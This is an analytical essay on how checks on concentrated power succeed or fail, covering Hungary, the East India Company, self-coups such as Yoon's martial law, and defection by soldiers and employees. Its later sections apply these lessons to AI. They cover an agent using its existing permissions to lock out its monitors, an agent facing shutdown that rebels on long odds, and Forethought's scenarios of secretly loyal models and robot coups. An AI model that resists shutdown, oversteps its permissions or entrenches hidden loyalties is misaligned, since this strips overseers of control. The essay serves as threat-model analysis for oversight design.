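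By June, parliament had amended the constitution to end the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok. It also let the Supreme Court's judges elect their own president and set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removes that court's president, Péter Polt. Fidesz had used similar methods in 2011, when it lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 and ended the term of the Supreme Court's president early. European courts ruled against both measures. Magyar had promised not to break the rule of law to restore it. Giving judges a say in who leads them reduces the government's power, but a government that can dismiss a hostile president by amending the constitution could dismiss an independent one the same way. Gizińska expected Magyar to make the system more open without dismantling it, and to keep a strong prime minister's office.

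The government has moved quickly against corruption. In July it opened the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which can investigate, prosecute, and call on the police and the tax authority. In October the police arrested György Matolcsy, who ran the central bank from 2013 to 2025. ABC News' *Hungarian police arrest Orbán-era central bank governor on suspicion of fraud* (2026) reports that the bank gave foundations hundreds of millions of dollars in public funds under his leadership. He denies wrongdoing. In November the authorities detained Orbán's younger brother, Áron, in an investigation into human trafficking and influence peddling, according to Associated Press' *Hungarian authorities detain Viktor Orbán's younger brother for suspected human trafficking* (2026).

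Investigators suspect Miklós Seszták, a former development minister, of taking more than 11 billion forints in bribes. Budapest Business Journal's *Billions Hidden in Homes and Buried in Forest Seized* (2026) reports that investigators found 5.07 billion forints, €2.66 million and $1.26 million in cash, some of it in farm buildings and some buried in a forest. Seszták's lawyer says the money doesn't belong to his client.

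Fidesz has called the office a "political police" since it opened, according to Pester Lloyd's *Abrechnung mit Ansage* (2026). Orbán says his brother is innocent and that he himself is the real target. The office's head, Anna Unger, denies that it has chosen its targets in advance, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Ungaria, pe urmele averilor ilegale* (2026). The courts have yet to test the evidence, so it is too early to tell who is right. But the leaders of Fidesz and its smaller ally told Seszták to give up his seat in parliament, which suggests they don't regard every case as persecution.

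So far the state has recovered very little. Mediapool.bg's *Унгарските власти запорираха 24.4 млн. евро на бивш министър на Орбан* (2026) reports Magyar's figure of €24.4 million for the assets frozen in Seszták's case. Even by Szelényi's lower estimate, that is about half a per cent of what corruption cost Hungary in a single year. According to Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026), Mészáros has had to return money worth 150 million Czech crowns, roughly one part in 700 of his fortune of about 107 billion.

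### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the clearest case of a company outgrowing a check on its power. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and for most of the next 150 years it traded in India only because local rulers allowed it. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal Empire, lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

That check stopped working after 1757, when the Company's army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had conspired with one of the ruler's commanders, whom the Company then put on the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the Company had also defeated, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a surplus of £1.65 million a year. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. By the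 early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army by the historian William Dalrymple's estimate.

No one in Bengal could now punish the Company. In 1769 and 1770 a famine there killed at least a million people, and by some estimates as many as ten million. The Company kept collecting taxes by force, and in 1771 it raised its dividend to 12.5 per cent.

Parliament could still check the East India Company, but the Company had long been subverting that check. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the Company had recently spent more than £80,000 on bribes and favours. By the 1760s many members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats. Robert Clive held one seat and controlled several others. From 1767 the Treasury also had a stake in the Company's success, because the Company paid it £400,000 a year.

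In 1772 a financial crisis left the East India Company unable to pay its debts, and it asked the government for a loan. It got £1.4 million, but in exchange it had to accept Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773. The act created a governor-general and a council to run Bengal, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about Indian affairs. It worked badly because the council could outvote the governor-general, and because letters took about six months to reach India, so London often learned of a war long after it had begun.

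In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a stronger bill, which would have given control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Commons passed it, but the Company campaigned against it, and George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government. William Pitt formed a new government with the Company's support and passed a milder law in 1784. The Company kept its trade and its power to appoint officials, but a new Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, could direct its policy on war, government and taxation.

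Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. It transferred the government of India and the Company's army to the Crown in 1858, after the Company's Indian soldiers had started a large rebellion. After the tax grant of 1765, Parliament took 19 years to put ministers in charge of policy and 93 years to end the Company's rule.

Indians bore most of the harm in the meantime, and they had no vote for the Parliament that was supposed to protect them. Parliament therefore dealt with the Company's debts sooner than with its cruelty. When it tried Warren Hastings, a former governor-general, for misrule, the trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal. The transfer of power to the Crown in 1858 did not make the government of India accountable to Indians either, and millions more died of famine under the Crown in the 1870s.

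### What made reversal possible

Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points. Post-communist countries that changed governments more often also made more progress with economic reform. Causation may partly run the other way, since captors have good reason to suppress newspapers and rig elections. But the cases make it plausible that civil liberties themselves help reduce capture.

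South African courts and the Public Protector could act because Zuma did not control the careers of the people in those offices. Hungary formally had similar offices, but Fidesz chose who filled them, and none of them stopped Orbán. To check state capture, an office has to be independent before the capture starts. Anna Unger similarly warned, based on Orbán's rule, that even a country whose democracy has worked well for 200 years can't rely only on norms and institutions.

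The press matters because people can only react to what they know. The leaked emails made the Gupta network impossible to deny, whereas Putin took control of television before he moved against Yukos. Secrecy remains a problem even after a captor has gone. In 2026 South Africa's State Security Agency asked a court to hold the fraud trial of former spies in private. Mail & Guardian's *Media wins sight of SSA’s secrecy application* (2026) reports that media companies obtained a redacted copy of the request.

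Captors who needed outside money were open to pressure from those who controlled it. In 2016 South Africa's largest banks closed the accounts of the Guptas' companies, which made it hard for the companies to pay staff. The East India Company submitted to Parliament because it needed a loan. The European Union had frozen about €17 billion of Hungary's funds, or about 7 per cent of the country's GDP, over breaches of the rule of law. The freeze hurt a struggling economy, though it did not remove Orbán, and Tisza's main economic promise was to get the money released. The freeze also gave the EU some influence over Orbán's successor. In April about ten of the 27 conditions remained wholly or partly unmet, and Csaky urged the European Commission to hold back payment until Hungary could show results. Putin's government had rising oil revenues and did not depend on a comparable lender.

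If courts, newspapers and lenders all fail to restrain the private interests that have captured a state, a stronger rival may still subdue them. The Russian presidency subdued the oligarchs in about four years, far faster than South African prosecutors have dealt with the Guptas. The people harmed by the capture benefit only if they have some influence over the rival. Hungarian voters had such influence over Tisza, but Bengali peasants had none over the British Parliament.

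## Self-coups

In a self-coup, a leader who already governs illegally seizes extra power or time in office. A president already commands the government's police and army, whereas businessmen have to buy or win influence over it. The leader usually acts against whoever could stop him, such as a parliament about to impeach him or voters who have just rejected him.

A self-coup differs from an ordinary coup, in which other people remove the leader, as General Augusto Pinochet's forces removed President Salvador Allende of Chile in 1973. It also differs from the slow weakening of courts and legislatures by formally legal steps, as in Hungary under Orbán. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) identifies self-coups by their suddenness, their illegality and the leader's direct role. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright discuss a borderline case in Asia Times (December 2024).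 In 2017 Evo Morales of Bolivia won a court's approval to run for president again, despite a constitutional limit that voters had declined to lift. Chin and Wright think this may have harmed democracy but was not a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

When a leader weakens democracy slowly, opponents have more time to respond, and usually some elections. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, studied 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader who was eroding democracy, or his party, sought another term. The incumbents lost 22 of the 54 contests in democracies but only 8 of the 51 in autocracies. Voters therefore seem to have a fair chance of reversing the damage if they act early, but a leader who carries out a self-coup tries to take that chance away at once.

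### Why the counts differ

Goldsmith combined eight existing datasets with new research and counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Another 90 events nearly met the criteria. Chin and Wright counted 46 attempts since 1945, in a dataset they described as forthcoming, but they included only attempts by democratically elected leaders. In a University of Essex doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), Zhu counted 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023.

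Zhu's figure differs mainly because it covers only attempts, legal or illegal, to stay in office beyond the original limit. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2022) lists 279 cases of leaders who reduced the constraints on their own power. Zhu kept 50 of them and dropped the rest because those leaders had not tried to extend their time in office. Zhu includes Carlos Menem because he changed Argentina's constitution so that he could run again in 1995. A definition that requires an illegal act would exclude Menem, since he made the change legally and with the main opposition party's agreement.

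Researchers can also agree that a self-coup happened but disagree about when. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress in April 1992, which made *autogolpe*, the Spanish word for a self-coup, widely known. But Zhu dates Fujimori's self-coup to 1993, when a new constitution allowed him a second consecutive term.

The sources agree more closely on success rates than on counts. More than four in five of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright recorded succeeded, as did 64 of Zhu's 83 (77 per cent). Ordinary coups succeed about half the time. Zhu's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024) reports 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successes and 408 failures between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent.

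In Zhu's data, all ten leaders who abolished term limits succeeded, as did all seven who had themselves declared leader for life. None of the three who refused to accept an election defeat succeeded. Zhu infers that the outcome depends less on how flagrantly a leader violates the constitution than on how far he controls the army, courts and legislature. Some of the most blatant methods never failed, though there are few cases of each.

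### The selection effect

The datasets include only leaders who attempted a self-coup, so a success rate of 80 per cent does not measure how often the checks on elected leaders fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 leaders are tempted to seize power, and that courts, parliaments and the fear of prison deter 95 of them. If the other five try and four succeed, the success rate is 80 per cent, even though the checks stopped 96 of the 100.

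Now suppose that only ten leaders were tempted and the checks deterred five. If four of the other five succeeded, the success rate would still be 80 per cent, but the checks would have held only six times in ten. Nobody has counted the leaders who were tempted and did nothing, so we can't tell from the success rate alone which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Zhu sets out the reasoning for ordinary coups. Let *p* be the plotters' chance of success, *B* what they gain if they win, and *C* what they lose if they fail. They should act only if

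*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If plotters stand to gain about as much as they stand to lose, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds one half. Since 1950 plotters have attempted a coup in only about 4 per cent of country-years (one country observed for one year), which suggests that most would-be plotters don't like their odds. Zhu thinks the actual success rate of 49.9 per cent somewhat supports the theory. The support is weaker than it looks, because if all plotters waited for better than even odds, clearly more than half of attempts should succeed. Some plotters must overestimate their chances, or act because they fear for their lives.

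The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate for coups from 54 to 41 per cent. Undiscovered plots would lower it further, and a president who considers a self-coup and drops the idea may leave no trace.

Selection affects both kinds of coup, so it does not by itself explain why self-coups succeed more often. The obvious explanation is that a sitting leader, unlike other plotters, can use the state's money, influence judges and commanders, and present his actions as legal.

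But a sitting leader also has more to lose, so he has reason to wait for better odds, which would raise the success rate even if the checks on him were just as strong. Suppose that lasting power is worth 10 to anyone who wants it, and prison is worth −10. A colonel who stays in his barracks gets 0, so he should act if his chance of success is above 50 per cent. A president halfway through his term already has something worth, say, 5, so he should act only if his chance is above 75 per cent. At 60 per cent, a self-coup is worth only 2 to him (six-tenths of 10, minus four-tenths of 10), which is less than he gets by waiting.

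By the same arithmetic, a cornered president is dangerous because he may have reason to attempt a self-coup even when it is likely to fail. If he expects to lose office next week and probably go to prison, waiting might be worth −5 to him, and a self-coup is worth attempting at any chance of success above 25 per cent. Some of the best-known failed self-coups seem to fit this pattern.

### Peru and Tunisia

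On 5 April 1992 Fujimori sent troops to Congress, dissolved it, suspended the constitution and began ruling by decree. The armed forces supported him, and so did most Peruvians, who were tired of inflation and a guerrilla war. Foreign governments suspended aid, and he agreed to let voters elect a new congress, which wrote the constitution that allowed him to run again. He won in 1995 and in a disputed election in 2000, but his government collapsed later that year in a corruption scandal, and he fled to Japan. A Peruvian court eventually sentenced him to 25 years in prison for human rights crimes.

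In Tunisia, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament on 25 July 2021, and an army vehicle blocked the parliament's gate. He invoked an emergency clause that required parliament to remain in session. The constitution also provided for a constitutional court that could rule on whether an emergency should continue, but the court did not exist because the political parties had never agreed on its judges. The following year Saied dissolved parliament, dismissed dozens of judges and introduced a new constitution. In 2024 he won re-election with about 90 per cent of the official vote, after the authorities had jailed or disqualified most of his serious rivals.

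Pedro Castillo attempted a self-coup very similar to Fujimori's, and it lasted about two hours. On 7 December 2022, when Peru's Congress was about to vote on removing him from the presidency, Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Several of his ministers resigned, and the armed forces and the police jointly refused to support him. Congress removed him that afternoon, and the police arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison.

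Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze consider the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 an attempted self-coup by Donald Trump, and compare it with self-coups elsewhere. They find that self-coups succeed when the military backs them and fail when it doesn't. The two Peruvian cases fit this pattern. Chin and Wright similarly attribute most failures to defections by officers and party leaders. But if more than four-fifths of the 46 attempts they count succeeded, at most nine failed, so the explanation rests on few cases. Officers may also support whoever they expect to win, in which case their support partly results from the leader's strength and is not an independent check on it.

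A successful self-coup also seems harder to undo than an ordinary coup. Zhu found that countries' scores on a standard measure of democracy fell sharply after ordinary coups but typically recovered within two years, whereas they stayed down after leaders extended their own time in office. One reason for the difference may be that some ordinary coups overthrow dictators. Goldsmith found that more foreign economic aid after a self-coup tended to make competitive elections less likely, so aid may help these leaders stay in power.

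### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and his party never had a majority in the National Assembly. The opposition impeached senior officials and pressed for investigations of his wife. After winning the April 2024 parliamentary election in a landslide, it also threatened to cut his budget.

According to an analysis by the German research institute GIGA (2025), plans for martial law existed as early as March 2024. Yoon appointed men from his old high school to important posts in the army, police and intelligence service, and the defence minister secretly met commanders of the units Yoon would need. Yoon also tried to manufacture an emergency. In October 2024 South Korean military drones flew over the North Korean capital. North Korea protested but did not attack. An appeal court found in December 2026 that Yoon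 had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m., blaming supporters of North Korea who he said had infiltrated the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, and the president has to lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so to keep martial law in place, Yoon had to ensure that fewer than 151 voted to lift it.

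Special forces and military intelligence units set out for the Assembly and the National Election Commission, which Yoon suspected of hiding election fraud. They had orders to arrest leading politicians. They took the commission's buildings easily, but the helicopters bound for the Assembly arrived about 40 minutes late. An officer responsible for the restricted airspace over Seoul had refused them clearance because nobody would tell him why they were flying.

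Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked citizens to come and defend it. Politicians climbed the fence to get past the police, while staff piled furniture against the doors and civilians stood in the soldiers' way. Some soldiers broke windows and entered the building, but others stalled or did not carry out their orders. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, which he did not do. Still, GIGA stresses that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed unlawful orders, and thinks a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

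At about one in the morning, 190 members met and voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party, but the other 172 votes would have been enough to pass the motion. If his party had controlled the Assembly, the motion would have needed many more of his allies to vote against him.

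Removing Yoon took four months. A first impeachment motion failed because nearly all his party's members boycotted the vote. A second passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed. At least six Constitutional Court judges had to uphold the impeachment, but three of the court's nine seats were vacant, so any single judge could have kept him in office. The acting president refused to fill the vacancies, and the Assembly impeached him as well. The next acting president appointed two judges. Meanwhile, Yoon stayed in his residence, and his bodyguards turned back the first attempt to arrest him. Investigators finally detained him on 15 January 2025. On 4 April all eight judges voted to remove him from office.

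A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The presiding judge said that Yoon had meant to seize unchecked power for a "considerable" time (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). The former defence minister received 30 years. The law allows only death or life imprisonment for leading an insurrection (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty on appeal, although South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997.

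The appeal court will rule on Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection case on 26 January 2027. At the final hearing, Yoon argued that he had acted within his constitutional rights to alert the public that the opposition had paralysed the state. Yoon Min-sik (2026), in *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*, reports that the former national police chief, who was also on trial, said he deeply regretted not having actively opposed the orders.

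The life sentence is therefore not final, but Yoon's seven-year sentence is. The Supreme Court upheld it in July 2026, in the first of the martial law cases to reach the court, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). His offences in that case included using his bodyguards to obstruct his arrest. In the drone case, the appeal court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December, after interpreting the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had. Two days earlier, eight of Yoon's ten criminal cases were unresolved, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026).

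The threat of such punishment did not deter Yoon, even though South Korea had already punished a president for seizing power. In 1996 a court sentenced the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan to death for the coup that had brought him to power, but an appeal court reduced the sentence to life in prison, and he received a pardon in 1997. A leader who expects a pardon, or expects to win, may not give much weight to the maximum sentence.

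### Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. He had spent years claiming without evidence that the country's voting machines were open to fraud. The commanders of the army and the air force later testified that he had discussed with them using emergency powers to overturn the result, and that they had refused to take part. The air force commander said the head of the navy had offered Bolsonaro his troops. Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping the army would step in.

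In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one of attempting a coup and related crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted seven of his allies, including the former head of the navy. Bolsonaro denies that he planned a coup.

Alexandre de Moraes, who oversaw the investigation of Bolsonaro and voted to convict him, was a target of an assassination plot that formed part of the case. Luiz Fux, the dissenting judge, argued that the court had no jurisdiction and voted to acquit. A verdict is easier to reject when the court looks like a party to the dispute. But neither Moraes's involvement nor Fux's dissent disproves the evidence, much of which came from Bolsonaro's own commanders and a former aide.

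The judges also resisted strong pressure from the United States. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution as one reason, and the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and he began serving his sentence in November. The United States later exempted some major exports, such as coffee and beef, from the extra tariff and lifted the sanctions on Moraes. Brazil's own Congress threatened the sentence more directly. In December 2025 it passed a bill that would greatly shorten Bolsonaro's time in prison. Lula vetoed the bill the following month, but Congress can override a veto.

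### Lawful authority as an advantage

A colonel who plans a coup has to persuade other officers to follow orders he has no right to give. A president's orders look valid until somebody decides they are not, and the soldier who receives one may have only minutes to decide. An AI agent could be in a position similar to the president's if people had already given it authority. For example, an agent that manages a company's computer accounts could use its existing permissions to lock out the staff who monitor it, while an outside attacker would first have to break in.

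The South Korean Assembly could stop Yoon because its members could meet without his permission and end martial law by a simple majority. Tunisia's constitution contained a similar safeguard, but the court that was supposed to apply it had no judges. As with state capture, the overseer must already be in place and able to act without the cooperation of the agent it oversees. It must also act quickly enough. The Assembly had about two and a half hours, partly because the helicopters were late, whereas an AI agent could change every password in a company in seconds.

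Emergency powers also give their holder a reason to want an emergency, and Yoon's drone flights show that a leader may try to provoke one. If an AI agent gets wider permissions during a cyberattack, for instance, someone other than the agent should decide whether a cyberattack is happening.

We can't estimate from these cases how likely an AI agent would be to attempt something similar or to succeed, least of all from the 80 per cent success rate for presidents. But a president about to be removed has little to lose by attempting a self-coup, and the same reasoning may apply to any agent that weighs its chances. An agent that expects to keep working towards its goals has something to lose by rebelling. One that expects its operators to shut it down tomorrow, and cares about what happens afterwards, is closer to Castillo's position on the day of the vote, and might act even if it would probably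 fail.

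## Defection by employees, officials and soldiers

Pedro Castillo's order to dissolve Peru's Congress had no effect because the army and the police refused to enforce it. Formal checks also depend on people's cooperation. A court has no troops, so a ruling against a government changes nothing unless officials carry it out. A law against fraud is of little use if nobody who has seen the accounts talks to an investigator. Even a leader who appoints friendly judges and rewrites the constitution needs thousands of people to follow his orders. Defection means some of them refuse an order, expose what is going on, or leave.

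### What defection costs

A person who refuses an order can stop it directly, but whoever gave it can still punish them. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. Many people therefore refuse quietly, by losing the paperwork, asking for the order in writing, or stalling, as some South Korean soldiers did in December 2024. Quiet refusal is safer because it is hard to prove, but that also means it gives others no example to follow.

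One person can be enough to expose wrongdoing, because a document given to a regulator, a court or a journalist is just as convincing if only one person copied it. Exposing wrongdoing often damages that person's career. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82 per cent of employees who had exposed corporate fraud under their own names had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

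Unlike soldiers, who become deserters if they leave, most civilians can legally quit, but quitting can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

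An organisation can also replace the people who leave, and it then has fewer critics inside. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused and left, and the next official in line fired Cox the same evening. The public learned from the departures what Nixon was doing, and the outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

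Defection can also defeat a check. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which existed partly to restrain the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Employees' interests will not always match the public's, and many of these employees stood to lose money from a planned share sale if the company fell apart.

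### How refusal spreads

Few people want to be the only one who disobeys. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

Suppose an officer orders ten soldiers to fire on a crowd. Each soldier has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse before he will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one soldier at each number. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses first, which is enough for the soldier with threshold 1 to refuse. Their two refusals are enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have refused.

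If the second soldier's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first soldier still refuses, but the other nine fire because each is waiting for at least two refusals. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and interviews beforehand would have found almost identical opinions in both squads. This is one reason defection is so hard to predict, including for the leader who gives the order.

Next, take the original ten soldiers and replace five of them with machines that never refuse. The result depends on which soldiers remain:

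| Thresholds of the remaining soldiers | Soldiers who refuse | Soldiers and machines that obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 10 |

If the officer chooses the five at random, there is an even chance that nobody refuses, because the soldier with threshold 0 is as likely to be replaced as to stay. The average number of refusals is less than one. An officer who knew which soldier had threshold 0 could prevent every refusal by replacing only him.

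Even in the best case, five machines still obey, and the officer can carry out the order if five are enough. The model also assumes that the remaining soldiers keep their old thresholds, but they might raise them, since a soldier has less reason to risk prison if a machine will fire anyway.

### Coups as contests over expectations

Naunihal Singh applied a similar idea to military coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), which combines a dataset of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 with detailed interviews about coups in Ghana. Singh argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem, although people often think of it as a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election in which officers back the side they prefer. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and being on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do and joins whichever side seems likely to win.

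Coup plotters win by making their victory look inevitable, which is why they rush to seize the radio or television station. Officers who hear a broadcast that the plotters are in control also know that every other officer has just heard it. Singh found that coups led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those led by the lowest ranks less than a third. Generals can more easily shape what others expect because they can call meetings and give orders that look normal.

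The Soviet coup of August 1991, which Singh discusses, failed even though its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They sent tanks into Moscow but did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. The evening news showed him standing on a tank outside the Russian parliament and denouncing them. At the plotters' televised press conference, their nominal leader's hands shook visibly. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit were unwilling to storm the parliament. The defence minister withdrew his troops on the third day, by which time three civilians had died.

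In Beijing two years earlier, refusal did not spread. When troops first tried to enter the city in May 1989, crowds blocked the roads and talked to the soldiers, and the army pulled back. The leadership replaced Xu Qinxian and brought in units from many parts of the country. On the night of 3 June the troops, including Xu's former army, forced their way to Tiananmen Square, firing on people in the streets. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to a few thousand.

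Moscow and Beijing differed in many ways, but soldiers' expectations plausibly explain part of the different outcomes. Soldiers in Moscow could choose between two authorities that both claimed to be lawful, and had seen on television that one of them was still free. In Beijing nobody with comparable authority publicly opposed the order, and Xu was already under arrest or soon would be. A formal rule can therefore matter even when it has no force behind it, because it helps soldiers guess which side their colleagues will take. In Seoul the National Assembly's vote gave hesitant officers a reason to withdraw that they could expect other officers to accept.

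### How often the army decides the outcome

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) compares nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The army supported all three that succeeded, in Pakistan in 1958, Uruguay in 1973 and Peru in 1992. Five of the six that failed lacked army support, including those in Guatemala in 1993 and Indonesia in 2001.

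In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to make it approve a loan, but he withdrew his threat when the Supreme Court ruled against him. The ruling did not restrain him for long, because his party won a large majority the following year and dismissed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber.

Nine cases are very few, and the choice of cases matters, since only a third of these attempts succeeded, compared with more than four-fifths of those that Chin and Wright counted. In some of the nine, the army may also have reacted to the leader's fall rather than caused it. In Ecuador in 2005, it abandoned President Lucio Gutiérrez after the congress had voted to remove him, and in the Gambia in 2016 and 2017, other West African countries sent troops to force out Yahya Jammeh. Among dictatorships, Pion-Berlin and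 colleagues count 18 successes in 21 attempts, probably in part because a dictator has usually already secured the army's loyalty.

American officers made their position known before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, walked with President Trump through a square from which the authorities had just cleared protesters by force. Milley later apologised publicly, and in November he said in a speech that soldiers swear no oath to a king or a dictator. After the attack, he and the heads of the armed services wrote to all their personnel that disrupting the constitutional process was illegal. On Singh's account, saying such things in public is useful because an officer who hears them also learns what other officers have heard. But the National Guard took hours to reach the Capitol, which suggests that an army that will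 not support a self-coup may still be slow to stop one.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan think defection is part of the reason, because soldiers can more easily change sides when the crowd isn't shooting at them and might include their relatives. In a 2008 article they estimated that defections by security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

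That number is far too large to take literally as a causal effect. Soldiers are quicker to desert a government they already expect to fall, so some defections must result from a campaign's success. But defections very likely have some effect of their own, because a government whose police will not clear a square has few other ways of clearing it.

### Employees who expose fraud

Company managers need accountants, engineers and sales staff, who can see what the company is doing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Employees therefore exposed about as many as auditors and the Commission combined, although exposing fraud was not their job.

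Employees exposed fraud more often when they could expect a reward. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there and 14 per cent in other industries. The difference may have other causes, but it suggests that legal rewards can lead many employees to defect by compensating them for what they lose.

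The same economists estimate that two frauds in three go undetected, so most employees who know about a fraud probably keep quiet. But a large conspiracy is still hard to keep secret. If each person who knows has an independent 2 per cent chance of talking in a given year, a secret known to 50 people has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting the year, while a secret known to five has about a 90 per cent chance. A manager who could commit the same fraud with five people instead of 50 would be much less likely to be exposed, even if those five were no more loyal than the rest.

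### Replacing the people who might defect

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove defection as a check on leaders. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader might staff an army or a ministry with systems loyal to him alone, so he would not have to persuade anyone to take part in a coup. After the coup, strikes would do him little harm, and he could eventually replace even his own supporters.

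A coup using robot soldiers could happen without anyone planning it from the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is doing the same. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, and the head of state later discovers that he can use them for a coup.

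In another scenario, the head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems, and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until some of them run military equipment. Human engineers would have had many chances to notice and expose the plan, but hardly any are left.

A leader would need to automate only part of the army. According to the report, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. On Singh's account, this is because a small force that everyone knows will never waver could convince the remaining soldiers that resistance is hopeless.

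All this requires AI far more capable than existed when the report appeared in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Office work is likely to change sooner. In Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun, one engineer directed dozens of copies of Claude. That project was legitimate, but a company could use the same arrangement to do something illegitimate with very few witnesses.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of the same check that requires no coup or ambitious leader. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, companies and government departments have less to lose by neglecting people. People may keep the right to vote while their votes lose influence, since money and political advice increasingly come from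 elsewhere. Organizations that refuse to automate fall behind competitors that do, so the process could continue even if most people dislike where it leads.

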